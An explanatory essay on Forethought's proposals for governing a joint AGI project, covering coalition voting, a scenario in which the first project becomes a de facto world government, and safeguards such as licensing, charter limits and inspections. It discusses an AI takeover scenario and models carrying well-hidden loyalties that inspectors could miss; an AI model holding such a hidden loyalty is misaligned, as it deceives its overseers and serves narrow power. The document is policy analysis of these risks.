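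In Forethought's treaty design, MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, for two reasons. First, each member would fear the others and demand checks on them. Second, few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a project that follows what the middle of the group wants is safer than one that depends on a single leader.

A simple calculation illustrates the second reason. Suppose each of nine leaders independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. A project under one of them carries a 10 percent risk. The chance that at least five of the nine want this is less than 0.1 percent.

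But in MacAskill's project the United States could decide most questions alone, so the risk for those decisions would still be 10 percent. He doesn't include appointing the project's managers or head of security among the major decisions that need six founders to agree, although an aspiring autocrat would want those posts first.

The leaders' intentions are also not independent of one another. Economic crises and political movements cross borders, and allies might go along with an authoritarian president out of fear or for money. In South Korea, one of the nine proposed founders, a president tried to suspend civilian rule less than two years ago.

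NATO's history offers some evidence. Its founding treaty commits members to democracy, yet Portugal was a dictatorship when it joined in 1949, and Greece remained a member under military rule from 1967 to 1974. Membership did not ensure democracy in either country, but neither government gained control of the alliance. Both were small members, however, and an AI consortium would have to withstand its largest member turning away from democracy. The shutdown switches might give the other members some time to respond.

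### When the first project governs everyone

MacAskill's larger worry is that the first successful AGI project could become a de facto world government. *AGI and World Government* starts with the people who decide what the AGI will obey, most likely the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion then turned AGI into superintelligence before anyone else caught up, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other countries and stop them from developing superintelligence. Nobody could force the project to share power, though it could still choose to.

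Each step is uncertain. Progress might slow because research needs more chips, and an army of robots needs factories, metal and electricity. Other governments would also see much of this coming and might threaten war or withhold equipment to get the model weights. Forethought calls its scenario speculative but argues that nobody can rule out an explosion fast and concentrated enough to produce it.

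If the project came to govern the world, company law would be a poor constitution for it. A chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it. Forethought therefore thinks this scenario strengthens the case for a government project, for involving several governments instead of one, and for temporary terms that they later renegotiate, though other considerations could outweigh it.

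Forethought would limit membership to democracies, partly because the US would never accept equal votes for everyone on Earth. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 percent of respondents approved of rule by a strong leader or the military. The share was lower, but still 31 percent, in the countries most likely to join. Members would have fixed voting shares, because a country might otherwise create digital citizens to gain votes.

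Forethought thus favors separate projects in one paper and a joint one in another. The difference comes mostly from what each paper assumes about the race, and nobody knows yet which assumption is true. If several companies can stay close in the race, keeping their projects separate preserves some checks on each. If one project will overtake the others regardless, it matters more who shares control of it.

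### Who could enforce the safeguards

Davidson has suggested that private companies could adapt and sell a central project's models. These companies would have a strong motive to complain if the project cut them off, but complaints can take years to resolve. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974 for using its control of local telephone lines to obstruct competitors, and the breakup took effect in 1984. During a dispute, licensees that held copies of the weights could keep operating with models that would soon be out of date, while companies that only had access through the project's servers would have to stop at once.

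The project's charter could also forbid it to lobby, buy political advertising or invest in media companies. Federal agencies already face limits on propaganda and lobbying. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken these limits in a social media campaign for a water rule, but GAO can only report violations, not punish them. Spending limits would also miss the project's most effective means of persuasion, its models' answers, which could influence millions of people without any advertising.

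Published rules for model behavior would address the danger more directly. In the constitution for Claude that it rewrote in January 2026, Anthropic instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic can change it. A government customer might also reject such a rule. The D.C. Circuit has already let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic partly because the company trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and an administration could object in the same way to a model that refused orders it considered illegal.

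Outsiders would also need to check that the model in use was the one that followed the published rules. MacAskill's draft treaty would require that the project's models not be loyal to any one country or person. A consortium would make this easier to check, because each founding country could send its own inspectors, who would have good reason to look for loyalty to another government. The inspectors would need access to the weights and training records, which would make both easier to steal, and they might still miss a well-hidden loyalty.

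Forethought points out that all of these safeguards depend on the project obeying rules. A company that stops selling good models loses customers to its competitors, whatever the law requires. A single project would keep selling them only because a rule required it to, and Forethought has seen no convincing plan for making a very powerful project comply.
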